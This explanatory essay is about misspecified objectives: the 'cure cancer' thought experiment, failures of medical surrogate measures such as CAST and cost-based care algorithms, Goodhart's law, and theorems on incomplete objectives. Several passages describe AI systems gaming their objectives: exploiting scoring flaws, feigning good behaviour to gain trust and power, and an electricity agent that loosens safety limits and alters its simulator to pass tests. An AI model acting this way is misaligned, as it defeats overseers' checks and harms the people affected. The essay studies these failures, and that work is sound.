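Requiring consent rules out forced surgery and secret experiments, but it then matters how the consent is obtained. A signed form doesn't guarantee an informed and voluntary choice, and a persuasive system could collect signatures by exaggerating the risk of cancer. Some patients, such as infants and people in a coma, cannot consent, so the designers must decide who can consent for them. Cleaner air prevents lung cancer, but no city could get permission from everyone who breathes it. A strict consent rule would therefore block efforts to clean the air, but loosening it would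 let the system decide when consent is unnecessary.

So far, the system has been minimising the number of cases. This is a poor target even for a system that respects consent, because a harmless tumour counts as much as a deadly one. If the designers keep both rules but have the system minimise deaths from cancer instead, it gains nothing by removing tumours that would never have hurt anyone. It can still gain by persuading patients to give up healthy organs, since even a tiny reduction in risk prevents some deaths.

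The system can also score better when people die of other causes, because they then cannot die of cancer. Suppose 25 people in a group of 100 would eventually die of cancer. A new heart drug would save ten of the others from fatal heart attacks, and three of those ten would later die of cancer instead. Cancer deaths would rise from 25 to 28, so the objective would count a good drug as harmful. The consent rule would not stop the system from withholding the drug, because it governs only the treatments people receive. Counting cancer deaths per person alive at each age would remove most of this error, but an extra month of life in constant pain would still count as a success.

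The last patch makes quality of life part of the target. Health economists use a unit called the quality-adjusted life-year, which multiplies each year of life by a weight, usually between 0 for death and 1 for full health. If a person lives through years *t* = 1 to *T* with weights *w*ₜ, the total is

*Q* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*_T

A system that maximises the sum of *Q* over everyone alive no longer gains from withholding the heart drug, and it has a reason to relieve pain. Killing everyone was the best action under the first objective but is now among the worst.

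The remaining problems are serious, although many of them are older than AI. Ten extra years count as ten for someone in full health but as five for a person whose weight is 0.5. A system short of money would therefore tend to save non-disabled people first, which many people regard as discrimination. If the total leaves out people not yet born, the system can ignore harm to later generations, but if it includes them, the system can score well by raising the birth rate. If the weights come from questionnaires, a system could improve the answers without improving anyone's health. Alexander describes an extreme form of this, in which a machine told to maximise pleasure stimulates the reward centres of people's brains and leaves them "blissed-out zombies".

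These patches improved the objective. A system that could only choose between screening programmes might do well with the final version, and doctors could argue about its weights as they already argue about health budgets. However, each patch was added after someone had imagined a bad action, so the final objective covers only the bad actions people imagined. *Book Review*, Alexander's review of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, likens such additions to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers kept adding to a mistaken model of the planets. A person may be able to check every possible action of a system that has only a few, but nobody can do that for a system that can invent new ones.

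An alternative to listing exceptions is to tell the system to cure cancer in the way its programmer wants. Alexander objects that a sufficiently powerful system might find it easier to change what the programmer wants than to cure cancer. He answers "Maybe" when asked whether it would help to specify what the programmer wants *now*, before the system can influence it. He worries that nobody knows how to write this as a program, and that a system that succeeded would give enormous power to whoever's wishes it followed.

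### The objection that it would know what people meant

Many readers find the exercise absurd, because a machine able to cure cancer would have to understand biology, hospitals and people, and so would surely know that nobody wanted a nuclear war. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has made this objection most explicitly, says that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals set by humans would also understand that it was causing those humans problems.

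Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, accepts that the machine may well understand this. But if the best plan for reaching a goal harms people, whoever set the goal must have left out something that people value. The machine can predict the harm and still have no reason to avoid it, because the harm does not lower its score. Alexander compares this to contraception. People know that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce, but they use condoms anyway.

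Understanding an intention is different from having been trained to pursue it. A hospital might pay a billing consultant a bonus for every point off the readmission rate. The consultant knows that the measure exists to keep patients healthy, but may still recommend more observation stays, because the bonus does not depend on health. Understanding the measure better would help the consultant find more ways around it. Bostrom generalizes this as the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which does not start rejecting addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

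This refutes the claim that such a system is impossible, but it does not show that anyone is likely to build one. Russell's reply starts from a machine that has an objective fixed in advance and uses its knowledge of people only to achieve it. Today's language models fit that description poorly. They learn what requests usually mean from an enormous amount of human writing, and their developers then reward answers that people judge helpful, so sensible interpretation is part of what training strengthens. A person who asks one how to cure cancer gets an answer about prevention, tumour types and clinical trials. Anthropic could tell Claude to look for "interesting" enzymes without defining the word. Alexander's 2016 claim that an AI told to cure cancer "will literally just want to cure cancer" is wrong as a description of these models, and an editor's note on *Superintelligence FAQ* now warns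 readers that the text is several years out of date.

The worry in its simplest form, that a machine will misread a plain request, is therefore much weaker than it was. The remaining worry is about the rewards used in training. Developers cannot measure whether a model did what a user really meant, so they reward high ratings instead. A model that understands people well is also better able to get high ratings, for example by giving a convincing account of why an untested cancer drug should work. Experiments discussed later show that such models do sometimes exploit flaws in their scoring.

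Sensible behaviour is also weaker evidence of a well-specified goal than it appears. If an AI of roughly human ability is told to cure cancer and takes up research, Alexander sees three possible explanations. Its makers may have specified the goal well, research may be the best option available to it so far, or it may be behaving well to gain people's trust and, through it, more power. Only the last explanation assumes a system that plans around its own testing. The second follows directly from the definition of misspecification, since an objective that works for a small set of actions can fail for a larger one, and ordinary requests to a chatbot test only a small set.

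Finally, a system cannot follow people's intentions if they have not settled what they want. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) quotes Russell as saying that what people ask for is evidence of what they want, but "not ground truth". Russell says a good robot would have asked Midas whether he was sure, and whether he meant his food, drink and relatives too. That question would have saved Midas because he would have known the answer immediately. But a patient choosing between three more months of life and freedom from nausea may not know which they prefer, and a society may never agree on how to share out a scarce cancer drug. However well a system understood these people, it would find no settled preference to act on, and somebody would still have to decide how to weigh the options.

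## Proxy measures in medicine and how they have failed

Doctors relied on measurable stand-ins for health long before medicine used AI. Someone with high blood pressure wants to avoid a stroke that may be 20 years away, so the doctor tracks their blood pressure instead. Drug trials use stand-ins too, called surrogate endpoints, which can save years. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that among women who had surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, a type driven by a particular growth protein, it took about six years for 20% to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die. A trial that counts recurrences as well as deaths can therefore finish in roughly half the time.

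### The CAST trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, early heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats often cause no symptoms, but patients who have more than ten an hour are much more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the beats, expecting this to prevent deaths. A pilot study of 500 patients tested whether drugs could suppress them safely but was too small to measure any effect on mortality, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

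The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute then sponsored a trial large enough to find out, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). It recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats on a portable heart monitor. By March 1989 they had found one for 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and they randomly assigned only those patients to an active drug or a placebo. A drug had therefore already improved the proxy in every patient in the comparison.

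The *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. That is 2.5 times the risk, or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heart rhythms, the events the drugs were supposed to prevent, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) puts the final count at 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

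The investigators continued testing moricizine, now in patients with weaker hearts. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped the trial early again because more patients on the drug died of heart problems in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

Investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) could not explain the excess deaths among patients taking encainide and flecainide. Some of the excess deaths were from shock after a new heart attack, a risk that counting extra heartbeats could not have revealed. Doctors may also have drawn too broad a lesson from the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they began avoiding flecainide in several heart conditions that CAST had not studied.

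### What makes a surrogate valid

Extra heartbeats really did predict death. The mistake was to infer that suppressing them would prevent it. Buyse and colleagues separate these claims by calling the first *individual-level surrogacy*, meaning that patients with better surrogate results also tend to have better outcomes. Anyone with a set of patient records can check this. The second is *trial-level surrogacy*, meaning that the effect of a treatment on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome, and checking it takes a collection of randomised trials. For each trial *i*, let *α*ᵢ be the treatment's effect on the surrogate and *β*ᵢ its effect on the outcome. Researchers fit the line

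*β*ᵢ = *a* + *bα*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

where *e*ᵢ is the part of the effect that the line misses. They then calculate *R*², the share of the variation in *β* between trials that *α* accounts for. If *R*² is close to 1, the surrogate result of a new trial is a good guide to what the treatment will do for patients. If it is close to 0, it is almost no guide at all.

A surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare without predicting how well a treatment works. When women with breast cancer have drug treatment before surgery, the surgeon sometimes finds no cancer left, which doctors call a pathological complete response. An analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients found that the cancer later recurred, progressed or caused death in these women at less than half the rate seen in the others. Yet the trial-level *R*² was only 0.03, so a drug that produced more complete responses did not predictably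 keep more women well. By contrast, recurrence-free survival, another surrogate, had an *R*² of 0.85 across eight trials in HER2-positive disease.

Buyse and colleagues offer three explanations for such a gap. A treatment can affect survival in ways the surrogate doesn't capture, as a toxic drug does. Another factor can also influence both the surrogate and survival, as when a less aggressive tumour responds better to drugs and is less likely to return whatever the doctor prescribes. Lastly, doctors act on the surrogate result. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to women whose tumours did not disappear, those women's survival may improve, which shrinks the survival difference between the original drugs.

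Regulators therefore ask for more than a correlation. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) calls for a clear biological mechanism and, in most cases, several randomised trials linking a treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on patients. Blood pressure meets this standard for strokes and heart attacks, and LDL cholesterol meets it for cardiovascular disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may also approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, provided the company runs further trials. In 2008 it approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because the drug delayed tumour growth. It withdrew the approval in 2011 after more trials found a smaller delay and no gain in survival, as *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* recounts.

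Even a validated surrogate can stop predicting outcomes reliably. In advanced colorectal cancer, time without tumour growth once predicted survival almost perfectly across trials, with an *R*² of 0.98. A later analysis, done when doctors had more treatments to offer after a relapse, found an *R*² of 0.46. A surrogate can also fail for a drug that works in a new way, because it was validated in trials of drugs that worked differently. An AI system that searches for unfamiliar treatments will therefore often rely on surrogates that nobody has validated for the ones it finds.

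### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give their sickest patients extra nursing and easier appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems use software to decide who should be offered one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used example sold by Optum. The software was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year.

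Suppose two women both have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One lives near a clinic and sees her specialists regularly, and her care will cost $14,000 next year. The other misses appointments because she cannot easily take time off work, and her care will cost $8,000. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $12,000, an algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will select only the first woman. If the second woman also develops lung disease, which adds $2,000, she still ranks lower despite having more conditions. A more accurate algorithm would not help her, because her predicted cost is already correct.

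Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in a study of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at an academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The program underestimated Black patients' needs because less money is spent on them than on equally sick White patients, partly because they have less access to care. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

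The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, according to Becker's Hospital Review. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut the excess by 84%. Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were supposed to use the score alongside other information, especially a doctor's judgement, according to a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The hospital did refer patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their doctors, but the score alone determined who was selected automatically. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that New York's regulators told the company to show that the program did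 not discriminate or to stop using it.

Later work found that extra data can worsen the effects of a biased target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital's data to train two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the next year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients. Past spending helps predict future spending, but including it makes the model more likely to select people who use a lot of care.

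A count of chronic conditions is a better target than cost, but it is still a proxy. It includes only diagnosed conditions, so it too misses people who rarely see a doctor. Ranking by need also assumes that the sickest patients gain most from extra nursing, but some may be too ill for the programme to help. To measure the benefit directly, a health system would have to offer places at random to some eligible patients and compare them with the rest.

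### The pneumonia model and patients with asthma

In the 1990s American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. In 1997 Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared several learning methods using records of about 14,000 patients, roughly 11% of whom had died. A neural network did best. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) later reported that in 86% of pairings of a patient who died with one who survived, the network assigned the higher risk to the patient who died, compared with 77% for a conventional statistical model.

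Another method, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients.

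The model estimated P(death | asthma, usual care), the risk for someone who gets the treatment hospitals normally provide. To decide who can go home, a doctor needs P(death | asthma, sent home). Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 15% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die under usual care. A model trained on the records would put asthma patients in the safer group, and a hospital that sent them home as a result would triple their risk of death. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the error, because asthma patients would have a low death rate in those records too.

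The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have removed the effect of asthma, but they worried that the network had learned similar rules that nobody had noticed. In 2015 Caruana's team returned to the data with a type of model that displays the effect of each input as a graph. It was about as accurate as the network, and it also wrongly showed asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and some heart conditions. Doctors can correct such a graph by hand, but they have to rely on medical knowledge because hardly any asthma patients in the records had gone without intensive treatment.

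### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Doctors raise blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which used reinforcement learning to recommend doses. It learned from about 17,000 intensive care stays at a hospital in Boston. The researchers grouped patients into 750 states according to measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Every four hours, the system chose from 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It gained 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if not.

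The researchers tested the policy on records of about 79,000 stays at other American hospitals and estimated that it would have done better than the doctors. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it recommended.

Survival is a much better target than cost, but the reward still left a lot out. The system received the same 100 points whether a patient recovered fully or needed dialysis for life, and it counted a death on day 91 as a success. The reward also arrived only once, after as many as 18 dosing decisions, so it gave little indication of which decision had helped. Other researchers added smaller rewards for improvements in organ function or blood chemistry, which reintroduces surrogate endpoints. MingYu Lu and colleagues (2020) tested a similar sepsis system and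 found that changing the reward, the length of the time steps or even the random numbers used to start training could substantially change the treatments it recommended.

Evaluating the policy on past records was harder still, because nobody had followed it. A common method gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles the new policy. If *π* is the probability that the new policy would choose a given treatment in a given state, and *μ* is the probability that doctors chose it, each patient's weight is

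*w* = ( *π*₁/*μ*₁ ) × ( *π*₂/*μ*₂ ) × … × ( *π*_T/*μ*_T )

with one factor for each of the *T* decisions. Suppose a policy always makes a definite choice and doctors agree with it half the time. The chance that they agree on all 18 decisions is 1 in 262,144, so among 17,000 patients there would probably be no complete match. Researchers get round this by letting the policy vary a little, so that partial matches count, but a few patients can still dominate the estimate. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of the field, warns that such estimates can have extreme variance, and that several methods may agree only because they share the same assumptions.

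The records are also confounded, as they were for pneumonia. Doctors give the most vasopressor to the patients closest to death, often for reasons that are poorly recorded. A policy that never recommended any would also seem to do well on the comparison of matching doses, because patients who received none were less ill. Three of the AI Clinician's five developers and some critics of these methods later wrote guidelines for the field together, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2019, in which they stressed the risks of learning from such records.

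The AI Clinician generally favoured less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and the randomised evidence on that preference is not encouraging. In 2023 the CLOVERS trial compared a strategy of less fluid and earlier vasopressors with one of more fluid in 1,563 patients with sepsis and low blood pressure. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial therefore does not support the idea that patients were dying because doctors generally gave too much fluid and too little vasopressor. The AI Clinician's recommendations might still help some people, because it adjusts doses to each patient, which CLOVERS did not test.

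The developers have kept working on the system. In 2022 a team led by Paul Festor worked with doctors to define four kinds of dangerous dosing decision, then retrained the system with penalties for them added to the reward. The retrained system recommended fewer of these decisions. The team again used past records to evaluate it.

### How researchers choose rewards now

Zhao finds that research on reinforcement learning in health care is still mostly about policies learned from past records, and that few researchers have tested whether these policies help patients. None of the obvious rewards is satisfactory. Deaths matter most but provide a sparse signal. Rewarding short hospital stays encourages hospitals to discharge patients too early, and rewarding patients for taking their medicine ignores whether it helps them. Phone apps that encourage exercise are easier to test, because developers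 can randomise the messages every day, but they usually reward an immediate response such as a walk rather than better health years later.

When designers combine several measures into one score, the weights they choose can decide which policy wins. Suppose one discharge policy keeps patients in hospital for nine days on average and 90.0% survive, while another keeps them for seven days and 89.8% survive. For every 1,000 patients, the longer stay saves two more lives and uses 2,000 more bed-days. The longer stay scores higher if a life is weighted at 1,100 bed-days, but the shorter stay scores higher if a life is weighted at 900. Someone might report either policy as "optimal" without mentioning the weight that made it so. Zhao argues that when small changes in a reward produce very different policies, researchers have found "a specification problem" rather than a winner. They should therefore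 vary the weights as a main part of the analysis.

Zhao also objects to enforcing absolute rules with large penalties alone, because a system can weigh the penalties against other gains. If the penalty for giving a forbidden drug combination is 1,000 points, a one-in-10,000 chance of giving it carries an average penalty of only 0.1 points, and the system will accept that risk for any larger gain. Removing the combination from the list of available actions avoids this. The same objection applies to the AI Clinician's retraining, which discouraged dangerous doses but did not rule them out.

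### Which failures a better measure could fix

These cases went wrong for different reasons, and more or better data would have helped some of them more than others.

| Case | Cause | What better evidence could fix | What people must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drugs in CAST | Omitted outcome: the count of extra beats left out the drugs' other effects | Counting deaths in a randomised trial | How long patients should wait for such a trial |
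| Care-management software | Biased measure: equally sick people cost different amounts | Predicting illness, or the benefit of extra care | Whether places go to the sickest or to those who would gain most |
| Pneumonia model | Confounded record: intensive care hid the danger of asthma | Evidence on what happens to similar patients at home | How much risk justifies a hospital bed |
| AI Clinician | Confounded record, short horizon and omitted outcomes | Randomised trials with longer follow-up | How to weigh survival against lasting disability |

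CAST is the simplest case because patients and doctors all cared more about survival than about extra beats, and a trial that followed about 1,500 people for an average of ten months settled whether suppressing the beats improved survival. The pneumonia model also had a sound target, survival, but the researchers needed evidence about a treatment that asthma patients had almost never received. Adding predicted health to the cost target removed most of the racial disparity in the care-management software, but it could not determine whether a frail patient with little to gain should get a place ahead of a healthier one with a lot to gain.

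Longer follow-up would show how many sepsis survivors end up on dialysis, but it could not determine how many such survivals are worth one full recovery. Zhao recommends recording who chose the objective and whose outcomes count. Where people dispute how to weight the outcomes, researchers should report the range of trade-offs instead of a single score. A hospital board could then see the deaths and bed-days expected under each discharge policy and choose between the policies openly, instead of adopting weights chosen by a programmer.

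## Why strong optimisation makes a flawed objective worse

Many measures that failed in medicine were informative until people acted on them. Extra heartbeats did predict death, and sicker patients do cost more on average. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is usually quoted in a wording popularised by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally this is false, since doctors have targeted blood pressure for decades and it still predicts strokes. Measures fail as targets for several reasons, and some of these problems get worse as the search for high scores widens.

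In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which optimising a measure can fail to serve the goal behind it. First, choosing the option with the highest score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Second, a relationship that holds among ordinary cases may break down among extreme ones. Third, changing a measure need not change the outcome it predicts, as the CAST heart trial showed. Fourth, people with something to gain can manipulate a measure once they know it counts. A wide search is enough to cause the first two, even if nobody cheats or confuses cause and effect.

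### Choosing the best of many candidates

Suppose a company uses a computer model to score 1,000 candidate drugs and develops the one with the highest score. Each score *S* is the sum of the drug's true benefit *U* and an error *ε* that is unrelated to the benefit. Both *U* and *ε* follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of √2, so the highest is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Benefit and error contribute equally to the differences between scores, so on average half of any score is benefit:

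average *U* among drugs with score *s* = *s*/2

The winning drug therefore has a true benefit of about 2.3. The model's errors average zero across the 1,000 drugs, but the winner's error is positive on average, because a drug usually needs an overestimate as well as a real benefit to come first.

The best drug on the list has a benefit of about 3.2, so the company loses nearly 1 by relying on the score. It still does far better than by choosing at random, which would give an average benefit of 0. With a million candidates, the top-scoring drug would have a score of about 6.9 and a true benefit of about 3.4. Widening the search therefore increases both the chosen drug's benefit and the amount by which the score overstates it.

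*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If benefit has no upper limit, errors are independent of benefit, and large errors become rare fast enough, as they do on a bell curve, then raising the cut-off for selection raises the average benefit of the selected candidates without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "benign" for cases where results on the true goal keep improving even though, among the top candidates, small differences in score become a weaker and weaker guide to differences in quality.

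### When a few errors are enormous

A model might be accurate for molecules like those in its training data but very wrong about a few unusual ones. Such errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. For example, suppose the error is *X* − 1.5, where *X* exceeds any number *x* of at least 1 with probability 1/*x*³. These errors still average zero, and their variance is only 0.75, compared with 1 before. Over all candidates, the new score has a slightly higher correlation with true benefit than the old one, 0.76 instead of 0.71. But about one error in 1,000 is larger than 8.5, which would practically never happen with a normal distribution.

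The table gives the approximate true benefit, on average, of the drug with the highest score.

| Candidates screened | Best drug available | Chosen with normal errors | Chosen with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

With ten candidates, selecting by either score yields equally good drugs. With 1,000, the winner on the heavy-tailed score typically has about 10 points, nearly all of them error. A company that watched only the scores would think its search was improving.

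Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the error is independent of the benefit and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the benefit does. As selection gets stricter, the average benefit of the selected candidates falls back to that of the whole population. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although in the drug example the company has only wasted its search and ends up with a candidate that is, on average, no better than a random pick.

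How much selection is too much depends on how often large errors occur. For some power-law errors, which become rarer only as a fixed power of their size, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) suggests a rough limit. Selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) may do harm, where *ρ* is the correlation between score and true value. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half the candidates, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit comes from a model in which true value has a maximum. When true value also has extreme highs, the harm can begin only with much stronger selection. Even so, a correlation that most medical researchers would consider high may be of little use for picking one candidate from a million.

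These examples assume that the error is unrelated to the benefit, which is often untrue in medicine. Suppose a laboratory test scores cancer drugs by how many tumour cells they kill in a dish. A poison that kills every kind of cell would score well, so the test would overrate some of the worst candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case of such a relationship. At every level of true value, the errors average zero and have the same variance, but worse options are more prone to very large errors. As selection gets stricter, the true value of the selected options falls without limit.

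The effect of strong optimisation depends on how errors relate to true value, as well as on how heavy the tail of the errors is. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse power-law errors that tend to be larger when true value is low, and find that true value falls towards its minimum as the score rises. It falls faster when the tail is lighter, because a very large error is then even stronger evidence of a bad option. But they also find that if true value and error are both normally distributed and true value varies more than error, selection keeps improving true value even when the two are correlated.

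Heavy-tailed discrepancies can also come from a single wrong assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose the algorithm underestimated this drift but was otherwise accurate. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The best version had a true satisfaction of 56,539, but the version that scored highest on the measure had one of 986. The researchers present this as an illustration of the risk, since no real users took part.

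### A budget that leaves something out

An objective can also fail when every measurement is perfectly accurate. Suppose a hospital has £90 million a year to divide between drugs, surgery and nursing. If it spends *x*, *y* and *z* million on them, let the true value be

*U* = ln *x* + ln *y* + ln *z*

The logarithms mean that doubling the spending on any service always adds the same amount of value, and a hospital with almost no nursing is a disaster whatever else it has. The managers forget to mention nursing, so the system maximises *S* = ln *x* + ln *y*.

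At first the hospital spends £10 million each on drugs and surgery and £70 million on nursing, for a true value of 8.9. As the system moves money out of nursing, the true value rises, reaching its maximum of 10.2 when each service gets £30 million. But the score can still rise, so the system continues. At £44 million each for drugs and surgery and £2 million for nursing, the true value is 8.3, lower than at the start. When nursing gets only £100,000, the true value is 5.3. That last shift raised the score by only 0.04 and lowered the true value by about 3.

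Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this pattern is common. They describe the world by a list of attributes, such as the spending on each service. People want more of every attribute, but a constraint such as a budget makes them trade one for another. The system receives a fixed objective that rises with some attributes and ignores at least one, and it keeps improving the score as far as the constraint allows. True value then eventually falls below any level that anyone cares to name, if two conditions hold:

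1. For every level *u*, the set of possible states with a true value of at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or unwelcome.
2. At least one ignored attribute can fall low enough for the damage to outweigh what the system gains elsewhere.

The first condition holds in the hospital example because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds generally if the values and resource requirements of different attributes add up, each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less value, approaching zero, and another unit of an attribute always requires at least some minimum amount of resources. If the first condition fails, a system could pursue at least one incomplete objective to the limit without this guaranteed collapse.

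The second condition is easier to change in practice. If the law required the hospital to spend at least £20 million on nursing, the system would spend £35 million each on drugs and surgery. The true value would be 10.1, almost the best possible, even though the objective still ignored nursing. The theorem also assumes that nobody revises the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a system can benefit people if they update its objective often enough, or if it leaves the unmentioned attributes alone. Designs discussed later use both ideas. The theorem is therefore a reason not to leave a system alone with an incomplete objective after early success, but it isn't a reason to avoid optimisation altogether.

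### How much a safe objective must contain

People might try to avoid the danger of incomplete objectives by supplying nearly complete ones. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's wishes an objective must carry before a very capable system can pursue it safely. They consider objectives that reward outcomes regardless of method. For example, people might reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how it should do so.

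In the model, a designer values each possible outcome between −1 and 1. The system has only a proxy for these values, which the designer may have written by hand or trained on human feedback. It has a correct description of how the world works, and it follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define an outcome as catastrophic if its value is below a safety threshold somewhere between two levels. The higher level is the value of the world with a robot whose behaviour is random and untrained. That robot will probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world about as good as it was. The lower level is the value of the world after a superhumanly capable robot with a random objective has rearranged it to suit that objective, which would probably be almost nothing to people. The danger comes from competence, because an incapable system can do little damage.

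In one example, an electricity company rewards a software agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the safety tests. Forbidding these two tricks would leave others, just as patching the instruction to cure cancer leaves other loopholes.

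The main result, Theorem 1, gives the least information *I*, in bits, that the proxy must carry about the designer's true values if the expected outcome is to reach the safety threshold:

*I* ≥ *D*(*v*, *b*) / *p*

where *v* is the safety threshold and *b* is a baseline, equal to the average value obtained by pursuing the best objective chosen without any information, plus half its standard deviation. The function *D* measures how far *v* is above *b*:

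*D*(*v*, *b*) = *v* log₂( *v*/*b* ) + (1 − *v*) log₂( (1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*) )

The remaining quantity, *p*, is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a fully informed system aiming for it could bring it about, averaged over the ways the world might turn out. If *p* is small, the objective must include a long list of fallbacks. For example, if each good outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the system may have to go through about a million of them to find one it can reach.

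With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million, *D* is about 4, so the objective must carry at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is about the size of a novel in plain text. Companies already collect far more human feedback than this, although much of it is repetitive or reveals little about what people value. Meeting the bound would not make an objective safe, because the theorem gives a minimum and the real requirement could be much higher.

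The conclusion that safe objectives are impractical therefore depends on how large the two factors are. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for their software agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list of fallbacks might contain millions or billions of outcomes. Millions of terabytes would be prohibitive, but *D* measures what it takes to identify a safe outcome, which is different from describing one in full. Someone can pick out a safe meal from a menu without describing every molecule in it. For *D* to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Almost every outcome that an arbitrary objective could lead to would then have to be worthless, to a degree that nobody has demonstrated.

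Theorem 1 also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one tells you nothing about any other. This is unrealistic, because someone who knows that a designer objects to a cancer drug that causes blindness can guess that they would also object to one that causes deafness. Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, which groups outcomes so that all members of a group have the same value but different groups remain independent. The same formula then applies, with *p* as the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that *p* could be as low as before, because similar outcomes might be possible or impossible together.

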